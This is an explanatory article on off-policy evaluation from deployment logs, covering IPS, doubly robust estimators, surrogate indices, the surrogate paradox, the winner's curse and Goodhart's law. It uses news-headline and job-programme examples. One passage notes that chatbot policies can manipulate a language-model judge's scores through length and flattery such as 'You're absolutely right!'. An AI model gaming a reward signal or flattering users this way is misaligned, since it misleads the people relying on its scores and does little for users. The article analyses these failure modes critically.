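# Proxy, Delayed and Manipulable Rewards in Logged Deployment Data

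## What is in a deployment log, and how is a new policy judged from it?

Off-policy evaluation (OPE) is a family of statistical methods that use data recorded under one policy to estimate how well a new policy would perform. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action a system may take in each situation. An action might be the article a news site puts at the top, the message a shopping app sends, or the answer an AI assistant gives. These systems log what they did and what followed. Their operators use the logs to screen new policies before trying them on users, because live trials take time and expose people to versions that may turn out worse.

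Each system is meant to improve some target outcome, which industry often calls the north-star metric. For a news site, this might be the number of readers who still visit next year. The log usually records something that can be observed sooner, such as a click, a purchase within the hour or a thumbs-up. A signal like this is called a proxy reward when it is used in place of the target outcome. An operator who relies on OPE therefore needs an accurate estimate of the logged reward, and a logged reward that tracks the target outcome. Statisticians have good tools for making the estimate accurate, but much weaker ones for judging whether the reward tracks the outcome.

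### The rows of the log

Each row of a deployment log usually has four entries. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, write them as (x, a, r, p) in their account of the Decision Service, a Microsoft system that chose stories for the MSN homepage. The context x is the information the system had at the time, such as the reader's location and past clicks. The action a is the story it displayed, and the reward r is 1 for a click and 0 for none. The propensity p is the probability that the logging policy (the policy that was running when the system recorded the data) would choose that action. Propensities are useful only if the logging policy chooses partly at random. The MSN deployment picked a story uniformly at random on a third of its decisions.

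Few companies publish such logs, but ZOZO, which runs Japan's largest fashion shopping site, did. Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020), in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, released its records from a seven-day experiment in which the site chose items either uniformly at random or with an algorithm that favours items with high past click rates. Each row gives user features, the item and its position, whether the user clicked, and the display probability. In the campaign that covered all items, users clicked on 0.35% of random displays and 0.50% of the algorithm's. Because both policies ran, anyone can predict one policy's click rate from the other's rows and compare the prediction with the observed click rate.

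Such a prediction is difficult because each row holds the reward of only one action. Nobody knows whether the reader who ignored one headline would have clicked on another. The log also contains more of the actions the logging policy favoured, so a plain average of its rewards measures the performance of that policy rather than the new one.

### Inverse propensity scoring

The quantity to estimate is the policy value: the expected reward when contexts arrive as usual and the new policy π picks the actions. Write π₀ for the logging policy and q(x, a) for the average reward of action a in context x. Multiplying and dividing by π₀ turns the value of π into an average over data that π₀ produced:

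$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,q(x,a)=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,q(x,a)$$

Replacing the expectation with an average over the n rows of the log gives inverse propensity scoring (IPS):

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IPS}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,r_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{p_i}$$

The importance weight w counts a row more heavily if the new policy would take that action more often than the old one did.

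Suppose a news site has two headlines for the same article, one plain and one clickbait, and shows each at random to 500 of 1,000 users. The plain headline gets 200 clicks and the clickbait headline gets 250, so the logging policy averaged 450 / 1,000 = 0.45 clicks per user. The policy "always clickbait" has a weight of 1 / 0.5 = 2 on every row with the clickbait headline and 0 on every other row, so IPS estimates that it would average 2 × 250 / 1,000 = 0.50 clicks per user. With 1,000 users, the 95% margin of error is about 0.05.

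We can use the same 1,000 rows to score "always plain", which gets 0.40, and any other rule for choosing between the two headlines. This reuse is the method's main attraction, since a live A/B test, which assigns users at random to an old or a new version, needs new traffic for each candidate. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the error of IPS across many candidates grows only with the logarithm of their number. They estimate that evaluating a billion policies takes as much data as 21 A/B tests.

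### Self-normalised and doubly robust estimates

Chance can upset the weights. Suppose the coin flips had put only 480 users in the clickbait group and 240 of them had clicked. The click rate is still one half, yet IPS returns 2 × 240 / 1,000 = 0.48. Self-normalised IPS (SNIPS) corrects this by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of rows:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{SNIPS}}(\pi)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

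In the example this is 480 / 960 = 0.50. The estimate has a small bias that vanishes as the log grows, but unlike a plain IPS estimate, it always stays within the range of the observed rewards. *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (Swaminathan and Joachims) constructs a case in which no policy can earn more than 2 per decision, but a policy that copies the logged actions can receive an IPS estimate at least as large as the number of available actions. An automated search for the policy with the highest IPS estimate will tend to find such a policy.

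One can also avoid weights altogether by fitting a model q̂(x, a) that predicts the reward, and averaging its predictions for the actions the new policy would take. This is the direct method, and it is only as good as the model. The doubly robust (DR) estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the weighted rows to correct it:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat q(x_i,\pi)+w_i\big(r_i-\hat q(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

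Here q̂(x, π) is the model's prediction averaged over the actions π would choose. Suppose the model predicts a click rate of 0.48 for clickbait, which would mean 240 clicks from the original 500 users. The log has 250, which is 10 more, so the correction is 2 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.02 and raises the estimate from 0.48 to 0.50.

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) proved in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* that the bias of this estimator is the average product of the reward model's error and the propensities' error, so the bias is zero if either the model or the propensities are correct. If the model is off by 0.1 everywhere and the propensities are off by 10%, the DR estimate is off by 0.01, while the direct method is off by 0.1.

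Saito and colleagues used the algorithm's rows in the fashion data, which come from real traffic, to predict the random policy's click rate of 3.5 per thousand displays. With 300,000 rows, the typical error was 1.03 per thousand for the direct method, 0.49 for IPS and 0.48 for DR. With 10,000 rows, the direct method did best, with an error of 0.80, compared with 1.90 for IPS and 1.20 for DR. A model with a modest bias can be more accurate than a noisy estimate when data are scarce, but its margin of error does not show the bias. In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) ran the direct method on a small sample of the same data and got a 95% interval of 4.38 to 4.74 clicks per thousand for the algorithm's policy, whose true rate was 4.20. The weighted estimators gave intervals about twenty times as wide, which contained the true rate.

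### What the estimate assumes

IPS requires the logged propensities to be correct. Agarwal and colleagues report that in practice they often aren't. MSN's editors sometimes lock a story in place, and a typical system then logs the editors' choice with the probability of the algorithm's choice. Suppose editors had forced the clickbait headline on some users, so that 600 of 1,000 users saw it and 300 clicked, but the log still recorded every propensity as 0.5. IPS would estimate the headline's click rate as 0.60, when it was actually 0.50.

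As Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, the weights should average about 1 for any new policy. In this log they average 1.2, so a simple check of the average reveals the problem. Self-normalisation would correct the estimate here, but not if the editors had stepped in only for readers who like clickbait.

When a log doesn't record propensities, analysts have to estimate them. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) used classifiers to estimate how likely a health-coaching chatbot had been to choose each tool and style of reply, and capped the resulting weights at 50. The results of such an analysis depend on the classifiers as well as the log.

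The second requirement is overlap, which means the logging policy must give some probability to every action the new policy might take. If the site had never shown the clickbait headline, IPS would score "always clickbait" at zero and SNIPS would divide zero by zero. Small probabilities are also a problem because they give a few rows enormous weights. In the advertising log that Lefortier and colleagues published, the average inverse propensity was about 12 for banners with one product and 3.5 billion for banners with six. SNIPS also became unreliable on banners with several products, and the researchers limited their benchmark to banners with one.

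Choosing well which actions to log can greatly reduce the data needed to evaluate a new policy. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) reports a simulation with 10,000 possible actions, in which the policy being evaluated used only the ten best. A log of 1,000 rows, concentrated on ten actions that a noisy model rated highly, gave the same accuracy as 100,000 rows spread evenly over all the actions.

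A common warning sign of poor overlap is a low effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted rows that would be as informative. For "always clickbait" it is 500, the number of users who saw that headline. But a high effective sample size doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tried to rank five chatbot policies from logged responses to 4,961 prompts. After they smoothed the weights, the effective sample size rose above 80% of the log, but the weighted estimator still ordered pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, about the same as chance. Each "action" here is an entire written response, and the logging model rarely writes what a different model typically would. They recommend having the new model write fresh responses and scoring those, which solves the overlap problem but makes the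 evaluation depend entirely on how accurate the scores are.

Finally, the reward mechanism must stay the same under the new policy. Reweighting changes how much each headline counts in the average, but leaves q(x, a), the reward that a given headline earns from a given reader, unchanged. Breaking news can shift that reward overnight, as Agarwal and colleagues saw at MSN, and the new policy can shift it too. The 250 clicks came from a site where half the headlines readers saw were clickbait. If every headline becomes clickbait, readers may learn to ignore it, and reweighting the old rows can't predict this change.

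### What the reward column leaves out

If all of these assumptions hold, 0.50 is a sound estimate of clicks per user under "always clickbait", but it does not measure any outcome that the site did not log. The formula would work equally well with another recorded outcome in place of r, such as whether each user came back the next month. More data, better weights and a better reward model all bring the estimate closer to the value of the logged reward, but they do not bring that reward closer to the target outcome.

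A logged reward can fail to measure the target outcome because it is only a proxy for it. A click on a clickbait headline shows that the headline attracted the reader, who may still regret reading the article. *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2024) gives clickbait as a known example of how an algorithm may increase short-term clicks but damage long-term engagement. Using a short-term signal in place of the later outcome relies on an assumption called surrogacy, which is roughly that the action affects the outcome only through the observed signals.

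The reward may also be late. Lee and colleagues at Thumbtack, an online marketplace, study push notifications meant to produce a conversion, such as a purchase or booking, within 30 days. If a user got the notification yesterday, a zero in the log can mean that they will never convert or that they haven't converted yet. Statisticians call this right-censoring because observation ends before the event has happened, so only a lower bound on its time is known. A logging system has to stop waiting for the reward at some point. The MSN deployment waited ten minutes for a click, which is reasonable for a homepage but too short to be useful for a monthly subscription.

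A policy may also be able to manipulate the reward, which means raising the recorded number by changing how it is produced or recorded, without improving the target outcome. Many developers use a second language model as a judge to score chatbot answers. Landesberg and Narayan note that these judges often give longer answers higher scores regardless of quality, and that flattering replies such as "You're absolutely right!" score well while doing little for the user.

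A live A/B test removes the need for weights, since the new policy runs and earns its own rewards. But a test of a week or two usually measures the same quick signals as the log and ends before the slow outcomes arrive. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Typical experiments at these platforms last between three days and three months, and in an earlier survey of 13 organisations, most ran for two weeks or less. The companies track the business outcomes they care about by the quarter or the year. The participants agreed that tests long enough to observe these outcomes directly would be infeasible, so the usual practice is to run a short test and extrapolate.

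In MSN's two-week trial, the Decision Service raised the click rate on one part of the homepage by more than 25% over the editors' ordering, while sessions per user and session length held steady or improved. This is some evidence against a clickbait effect at MSN, although two weeks is a short time for a reading habit to fade.

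## When can a short-term signal stand in for a long-term outcome?

Medical researchers faced this question long before website operators did. A trial that compares treatments by counting deaths can take years and thousands of patients, so researchers often measure something quicker, such as whether a tumour shrinks. They call the quick measure a surrogate endpoint and the outcome that matters the true endpoint. Correlation with the true endpoint is not enough to justify a surrogate, though researchers often relied on it.

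In a well-known failure of a surrogate, the heart drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed extra heartbeats but more than doubled the death rate. Patients who have frequent extra beats after a heart attack are more likely to die of cardiac causes. In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing the beats also prevents deaths. It randomly assigned 1,498 patients whose extra beats responded to drug treatment to encainide, flecainide or a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

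### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter standard than correlation. A variable deserves the name "surrogate" only if a test of whether the treatments differ on it is also a valid test of whether they differ on the true endpoint. To make this usable, he required that once we know a patient's surrogate, the treatment tells us nothing more about the true endpoint. With W for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the true endpoint, the condition is:

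$$P(Y\mid S,W)=P(Y\mid S)$$

Prentice stated the condition in terms of the death rate at each moment of follow-up, given the surrogate's history up to then. He also required the surrogate to carry some information about the true endpoint, since otherwise a variable with no bearing on survival could qualify. Extra heartbeats fail the test because a drug that reduced them did not reduce deaths.

Whether the condition holds depends on which treatments are being compared. In Prentice's example, blood pressure may serve as a surrogate for heart disease when doctors compare two blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when they compare cholesterol drugs, which can affect the heart by another route. Similarly, clicks might be a fair surrogate when a news site compares two fonts but a bad one when it compares two headline styles.

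A suitable surrogate can be hard to define even for a single kind of treatment. Prentice discusses a proposal to judge breast-cancer screening by the number of advanced cancers instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to meet two conflicting requirements. It must be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out are almost never fatal, and strict enough that screened and unscreened women face the same risk of death after an advanced diagnosis.

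### The surrogate index

Prentice's criterion is about whether a treatment has an effect, not how large it is. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, build on it to estimate the size of a long-term effect. They also replace the single surrogate with a set of short-term signals, because a treatment may work through several channels and one signal is unlikely to capture them all. The method combines two datasets:

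| | Treatment | Short-term signals | User characteristics | Long-term outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | recorded | recorded | recorded | missing |
| Past data | missing | recorded | recorded | recorded |

The analyst starts with the past data and fits a model that predicts the long-term outcome Y from the signals S and the characteristics X. Its prediction is the surrogate index:

$$\mu(s,x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S=s,\,X=x]\quad\text{in the past data}$$

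The analyst then computes the index for every person in the experiment and subtracts the control group's average from the treatment group's. With a linear model, this is the same as multiplying the treatment's effect on each signal by that signal's coefficient and adding the results. An operator with a deployment log can do much the same by replacing the reward r in the IPS formula with the index.

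Three assumptions must hold for the result to equal the long-term effect. Unconfounded treatment means that people with the same characteristics were equally likely to get the treatment whatever their outcomes would have been, which random assignment guarantees. Surrogacy is Prentice's condition, applied to all the signals and characteristics together. Comparability means that people with the same signals and characteristics have the same distribution of long-term outcomes in both datasets. The past data must also include people like those in the experiment, or the model has to extrapolate.

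Given these assumptions, the argument takes three lines. Within a randomised experiment, the average outcome in group w is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}[Y\mid W=w]&=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S,X,W=w]\;\big|\;W=w\big]\\&=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S,X]\;\big|\;W=w\big]\\&=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mu(S,X)\;\big|\;W=w\big]\end{aligned}$$

The first line splits the group by signals and characteristics and averages over the parts, which is always allowed. Surrogacy lets us drop W from the inner expectation in the second line. Nobody can compute that expectation yet, but under comparability we can replace it with the index from the past data. Subtracting the control group's average from the treatment group's then shows that the effect on the index equals the difference in average long-term outcomes, which is the causal effect because treatment is unconfounded.

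Neither dataset contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome. Athey and colleagues prove that, as a result, these data can never contradict the three assumptions taken together, so an analyst has to defend the assumptions with outside knowledge or other experiments.

### The headline example, a month later

Suppose the news site with the plain and clickbait headlines wants users to return the next month. Half its users are heavy readers and half are light readers, with the following rates:

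| | Clicks, plain | Clicks, clickbait | Returns, plain | Returns, clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy readers | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Light readers | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| All users | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Within each user type and headline, clicking and returning are independent. Clickbait therefore raises clicks by 0.10 and lowers returns by 0.05, but the site won't have data on returns for another month.

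In the meantime, an analyst fits an index on last year's data, when the site ran only plain headlines. That year, 77.5% of users who clicked came back, compared with 56.7% of those who didn't, a gap of 0.208. Clickbait adds 0.10 clicks per user, so the index predicts that it will raise the return rate by 0.10 × 0.208 = 0.021. Based on this prediction, the site would adopt the clickbait headline.

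Part of this error is confounding. Heavy readers return more and also click more, so they make up three quarters of the users who click on a plain headline but only a third of those who don't. In the index, a difference in return rates that comes from the type of reader counts as an effect of the click. Clickbait gets more clicks from both types but doesn't turn light readers into heavy ones.

Confounding would break surrogacy even if clickbait did no harm. Suppose heavy readers returned at a rate of 0.90 and light readers at 0.40 under either headline. Clickbait attracts proportionally more clicks from light readers, so the heavy readers' share of clickers falls from 75% to 70%, and the return rate among clickers falls from 77.5% to 75.0%. Among users who clicked, the chance of returning would then depend on which headline they saw, which violates Prentice's condition.

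Recording the user type removes this problem. An index that includes it predicts 0.90 for every heavy reader and 0.40 for every light reader, whether or not they click. These predictions are the same under both headlines, so the estimated effect drops from 0.021 to zero.

The true effect is still a fall of 0.05 in the return rate. Clickbait lowers the rate by that much for each type of user, whether or not they click, perhaps because the headlines make the whole site look low-quality. This effect doesn't operate through clicks, and more detail about the users can't reveal it. The analyst needs either a signal that responds to the damage or data on the return visits themselves.

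Athey and colleagues give a similar example with advertisements. If the past data come from informative ads, people who click are more likely to buy. A clickbait ad gets clicks from people with no interest in the product, so an index based on clicks alone will overrate it. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website should reduce the error, because visitors who feel tricked tend to leave.

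### How large the error can be

If treatment is confounded, the comparison is biased even before the index is applied. Suppose the site had shown clickbait to 80% of heavy readers and 20% of light readers, and the analyst ignored user type. The click rate would be 0.62 in the clickbait group and 0.28 in the plain group, a difference of 0.34, which is more than three times the real effect on clicks. An A/B test or a log with correct propensities avoids this bias.

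For a failure of surrogacy, Athey and colleagues derive the gap between the true effect τ and the effect on the index:

$$\tau-\tau_{\text{index}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(S,X)\;\frac{\rho(S,X)\,\big(1-\rho(S,X)\big)}{\rho(X)\,\big(1-\rho(X)\big)}\right]$$

Here Δ(S, X) is the difference in average outcome between treated and untreated people who have the same signals and characteristics. ρ(X) is the probability that a person with characteristics X got the treatment, and ρ(S, X) is that probability when we also know the signals. The error is small if the treatment has little effect on the outcome except through the signals, or if the signals nearly reveal who got the treatment.

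In the headline example with user type included, Δ is −0.05 for everyone. Knowing whether somebody clicked says little about which headline they saw, so the fraction averages 0.99 and almost nothing shrinks the error. (The remaining 1% counts as a failure of comparability, since last year's data contain no clickbait.)

When comparability fails, the error in the predicted effect is proportional to how much the treatment changes the signals. Suppose each click was associated with a return rate 0.4 higher when the site had fewer competitors, but the difference is now 0.2. For a headline that adds 0.10 clicks per user, a model fitted to the older data would predict a 0.04 increase in the return rate, while one fitted to current data would predict 0.02. Both models would predict no effect for a headline that left clicks unchanged.

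In these formulas, Δ depends on the long-term outcomes of people in the experiment, which have not been observed yet. Some recent methods try to work around this problem. *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) derives the range of long-term effects that remain possible when surrogacy may fail. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) uses stand-ins for unrecorded confounders. *Semiparametric Estimation of Long-Term Treatment Effects* (Chen and Ritzwoller, 2022) explains that if the past data also include the treatment, a different assumption can replace surrogacy and allow the treatment to affect the outcome directly.

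### The surrogate paradox

In the headline example, the proxy gets the direction of the effect wrong. Clickbait raises clicks, and users who click are more likely to return, but clickbait lowers returns. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) named this the surrogate paradox and showed that it can occur even with surrogates that meet the formal criteria statisticians had proposed by then. It can also occur when the surrogate causes the outcome to improve, so knowing that a treatment raises the surrogate and that the surrogate raises the outcome is not enough to tell whether the treatment raises or lowers the outcome.

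In 2013 Tyler VanderWeele proved that the paradox requires at least one of three conditions. One is an effect that bypasses the surrogate and works in the opposite direction, like the damage clickbait does to the site's reputation. Another is confounding between the surrogate and the outcome, like the difference between heavy and light readers. Ju and Geng had already noted in *Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions* (2010) that unobserved confounders can produce the paradox even when both average causal effects are positive.

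The remaining condition is that the treatment raises the surrogate for different people from those the surrogate helps. Suppose half the users are heavy readers and half are light readers, and another headline raises the click rate of heavy readers by 0.3 but lowers that of light readers by 0.1. Clicks rise by 0.1 on average. A click has no effect on whether a heavy reader returns, but makes a light reader 0.4 more likely to return, perhaps because it introduces them to the site. The average benefit of a click is therefore 0.2. The headline still lowers returns by 0.02 on average, because light readers, the only users who benefit from clicking, click less, and each loses 0.1 × 0.4. An index that includes user type can predict this loss, but only if the model lets the effect of a click differ between the two types. A linear model with one coefficient for clicks would predict a gain.

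*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* cites the heart drugs as a notable case of the paradox and says that the usual statistical checks on a surrogate don't fully rule it out. An operator's remedy depends on the cause. Better user data can deal with confounding and with clicks that help some people more than others, but an effect that bypasses the proxy requires a new signal or a longer experiment.

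### Six quarters in place of nine years

Researchers can test the index on an old experiment whose long-term results are known by hiding those results and trying to predict them. Athey and colleagues did this with Greater Avenues to Independence, a 1980s California job programme for people on welfare. In Riverside, evaluators randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and administrative records cover the next nine years. Over that period, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2.

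The researchers set aside the long-term Riverside results. They used past data on 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and hid which of them had taken part in the programme there. Their index predicted nine-year employment from each person's background and early employment, earnings and welfare receipt. With three months of signals, the index put the effect in Riverside at 1.1 percentage points, which was far too low. The estimate rose to 4.2 points with nine months of signals and 6.1 with eighteen.

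Assuming that the early effect will continue gives a much worse estimate. The programme raised employment by 11.7 points over the first six quarters, nearly twice the nine-year figure, because the control group later caught up. This method needed more than 25 quarters of data to come within two standard errors of the nine-year figure. The index was also accurate for earnings. From six quarters of signals, it estimated a gain of $239 per quarter, and the nine-year result was $249.

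The index was also more precise than the nine-year result. Athey and colleagues give a 35% reduction in standard errors, which comes from an earlier version of the analysis. In the 2019 working paper of *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues fitted the index on Riverside's own treatment group and used only employment as a signal. The standard error fell from 1.1 points to 0.7. In the 2025 analysis, the index's standard error with six quarters of signals was 0.6 points, about half that of the nine-year estimate.

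Discarding the last seven and a half years of data makes the estimate more precise because, over nine years, people lose jobs, fall ill or move away for reasons unrelated to the programme. If surrogacy holds, the early signals already capture the programme's full effect on employment, and these later changes only add noise. Otherwise, the discarded data contain part of the effect, and the smaller standard error makes the estimate look more reliable than it is.

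Athey and colleagues had the real outcomes, so they could also test the assumptions directly. To test surrogacy, they checked whether nine-year employment differed between programme and control members in Riverside who had the same early signals. The difference was 5.2 points with one quarter of signals and 0.4 points, indistinguishable from zero, with six. The comparability assumption held less well. Even with six quarters of signals, employment in Riverside differed by 1.1 points from that of similar people at the other sites, about three times the standard error, although the estimate was still close to the truth.

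Someone without the nine-year data could not have known that it would. If we drop the surrogacy assumption and use only the fact that a person is either employed or not, six quarters of signals are compatible with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points. Dropping the comparability assumption instead gives a range from −7.6 to +19.4. The estimate's precision therefore comes mostly from the assumptions rather than the data.

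The 2019 version describes a partial check that doesn't require waiting nine years. An analyst can use the six-quarter index to predict the effect after two, three and four years, then compare each prediction with the actual result. In Riverside the predictions stayed close to the results throughout. The Riverside index also reproduced the pattern across the other sites, where the programme's effects were smaller.

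This setting was favourable for the method because early employment naturally predicts later employment. Clicks are much less closely related to return visits. Several online platforms have run similar tests on their own experiments.

### Nine trials in development economics

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, repeated the exercise on nine randomised trials, with less encouraging results. The trials included cash transfers in Colombia and Mexico, deworming in Kenya and psychotherapy in Pakistan, with long-term outcomes measured 5 to 20 years after treatment. For each trial, the researchers fitted an index on the control group, used it to predict the long-term effect from earlier survey rounds, and compared the prediction with the measured effect. Comparability probably holds because the index comes from the trial's own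 control group, so the exercise mainly tests surrogacy and the prediction model.

The index underestimated the effects by 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations of the outcome on average, depending on the prediction method. The average true effect was 0.105 standard deviations. In eight of the nine trials, the estimates shrank towards zero. A true effect of 0.30 would typically have produced an estimate of about 0.09.

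Bernard and colleagues think the most likely reason is missing signals. For example, a programme can change a child's confidence or social skills, which the early surveys may not have asked about. More elaborate prediction didn't solve the problem. The average error was 0.059 for a model with a single signal, 0.049 for a linear regression on all the signals, and 0.057 for XGBoost, a machine-learning method. The researchers also found no sign that the error was smaller where the model predicted the long-term outcome more accurately. This fits the headline example, in which a model can predict very well who returns and still miss clickbait's effect on them.

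Adding background characteristics should reduce confounding, but it made most of the estimates slightly worse. Bernard and colleagues suggest that confounding had pushed the estimates up and missing signals had pushed them down, so removing the confounding left less to offset the downward error. In the headline example, both errors make clickbait look better than it is, so correcting either one helps. An analyst who sees only the estimates can't tell whether the errors offset each other or add up.

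The standard errors averaged 52% of those from the real long-term outcomes, a gain in precision like the one in the job-training study, but the estimates were often wrong. Bernard and colleagues still consider the method useful, partly because there is often no better alternative, and they suggest treating its estimate as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. That may be sensible for aid programmes whose effects are mostly positive, but it would be dangerous for the news site, where the click-based index gives +0.021 and the true effect is −0.05.

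## How can a policy pass offline checks and still make the real outcome worse?

In the headline example, the click-based index gave the wrong one of two options the higher score. An operator with a log can score thousands of candidate policies this way and launch the one with the highest score. Choosing from so many candidates makes an imperfect proxy more dangerous, because a policy can score highest either because it improves the target outcome or because the proxy greatly overestimates it.

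### A bias that differs between policies

Write the proxy value of each policy as

$$P=Y+B$$

where Y is the policy's value on the target outcome and B is its bias, the amount by which the proxy overstates Y. The index predicted that clickbait would raise the return rate by 0.021, and the true effect was −0.05, so B is 0.071 higher for clickbait than for the plain headline.

More data doesn't change this. With 1,000 users in the log, the 95% interval for the predicted gain runs from 0.008 to 0.034. With 100,000 users, it runs from 0.020 to 0.022, which is ten times narrower but still far from −0.05. A policy can therefore pass every check on the estimate of P and still have a large B.

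A bias that is the same for every policy does no harm. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant still ranks everything correctly. What matters is how B varies with Y. If Y and B follow a joint normal distribution across the candidate policies, the expected outcome of a policy with proxy value p is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid P=p]=\mathbb{E}[Y]+\frac{\mathrm{var}(Y)+\mathrm{cov}(Y,B)}{\mathrm{var}(Y)+\mathrm{var}(B)+2\,\mathrm{cov}(Y,B)}\,\big(p-\mathbb{E}[P]\big)$$

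The denominator is the variance of P, which is always positive. The numerator is the covariance of Y and P, which is negative when cov(Y, B) is below −var(Y). In that case, policies with higher proxy values have lower expected outcomes, and choosing by P is worse than choosing at random.

Suppose Y has a standard deviation of 1, B has a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation is −0.6. Their covariance is −0.6 × 1 × 2 = −1.2, so the numerator of the slope is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. The variance of P is 1 + 4 − 2.4 = 2.6, so the slope is −0.2 / 2.6 = −0.077. The standard deviation of P is 1.61, so a policy two standard deviations above average on P has a proxy value 3.22 above average, and its expected Y is 0.077 × 3.22 ≈ 0.25 below average. Expected Y falls further as the search widens, from 0.31 below average for the best of 100 policies by P to 0.40 below for the best of 1,000.

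The policy two standard deviations above average on P would be average on Y with a correlation of −0.5, and 0.89 standard deviations above average with no correlation. The operator can't determine which case applies using a log that contains P but not Y.

A correlation can't go below −1, so under this model choosing by P can do harm only if B varies more than Y. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) derive the same slope but assume that Y varies more, so they find that the outcome always rises. Their assumption is plausible when the candidates differ greatly in quality, but less so for a mature product whose candidates are all about equally good.

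### The luckiest estimate

The operator has only an estimate of P, with sampling noise. Suppose 100 policies have the same click rate, and each policy's estimate from the log has a standard error of 0.025. If the errors are independent, the highest estimate will be about 2.5 standard errors, or 0.063, too high. Even if all 100 policies were 0.02 worse than the current one, the policy with the highest estimate would appear to be about 0.04 better. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse or the winner's curse. The second name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

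This error shrinks as the log grows. A standard remedy is to choose a policy on one part of the log and evaluate it with IPS on another part, which doesn't share the random errors that helped the policy get chosen. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that such a correction fixes the evaluation but doesn't improve a bad policy. The correction also leaves B unchanged.

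The rows used to score a policy must be kept out of training the policy as well as fitting the reward model. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) explains that a doubly robust estimate still overstates a policy's value if the analyst trained the policy on the same rows. The benchmark's alternative is to leave out one part of the data at a time, retrain the policy on the rest, and score it on the part left out. This measures the value of the learning procedure rather than of one final policy.

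Offline value estimates can also rank policies in the wrong order. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared three algorithms that learn policies from logs of simulated control tasks. The algorithms' own value estimates were too high on every task. On the humanoid tasks, D4PG's policies looked best by these estimates but performed worst. Scoring the policies again with a separate OPE method greatly reduced the overestimates. Unlike D4PG, the other two algorithms try to stay close to the policy that produced the log, which may make their policies easier to evaluate.

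### Outside the range where the proxy worked

A model can be accurate on the log as a whole and badly wrong about the action it rates best. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example with unlimited, randomised, noise-free data. The action is a setting t between 0 and 1, such as the size of a discount. The true outcome rises steadily from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 0.99, then drops to 0 at t = 1. A straight line through the origin explains 96% of the variation in these data. Its highest prediction is 0.995, at t = 1, where the true outcome is 0.

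Splitting the data doesn't help, because both halves give the same line. The error is confined to 1% of the range, so it barely affects average accuracy, but that 1% contains the action an optimiser will choose. Bastani and colleagues prove that a flexible model can fail in a similar way, because the usual safeguards against overfitting make its predictions biased where data are sparse.

They also simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities to raise employment, and built the data so that no assignment rule could beat a random one. When they evaluated assignments with a predictive model, the direct method from the first section, they still estimated gains of around 60%, within the 22% to 75% range reported in published studies of refugee matching. The simulation doesn't prove that the published gains were false, and one of the research teams has since established gains without relying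 on a model. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported improvements from data-driven policies, 53 used the direct method, and 35 of those chose and evaluated the policy with the same fitted model.

IPS on held-out random data avoids this problem for a logged reward, because it uses rewards users actually produced. But if the reward is a surrogate index, which is a predictive model, the IPS estimate includes any error the model makes about the new policy's users, even when the weights are correct.

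The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control, a tendency now known as Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the version described here extremal Goodhart, and warns that the problem may not appear under weak optimisation, which stays in the range where the correlation holds.

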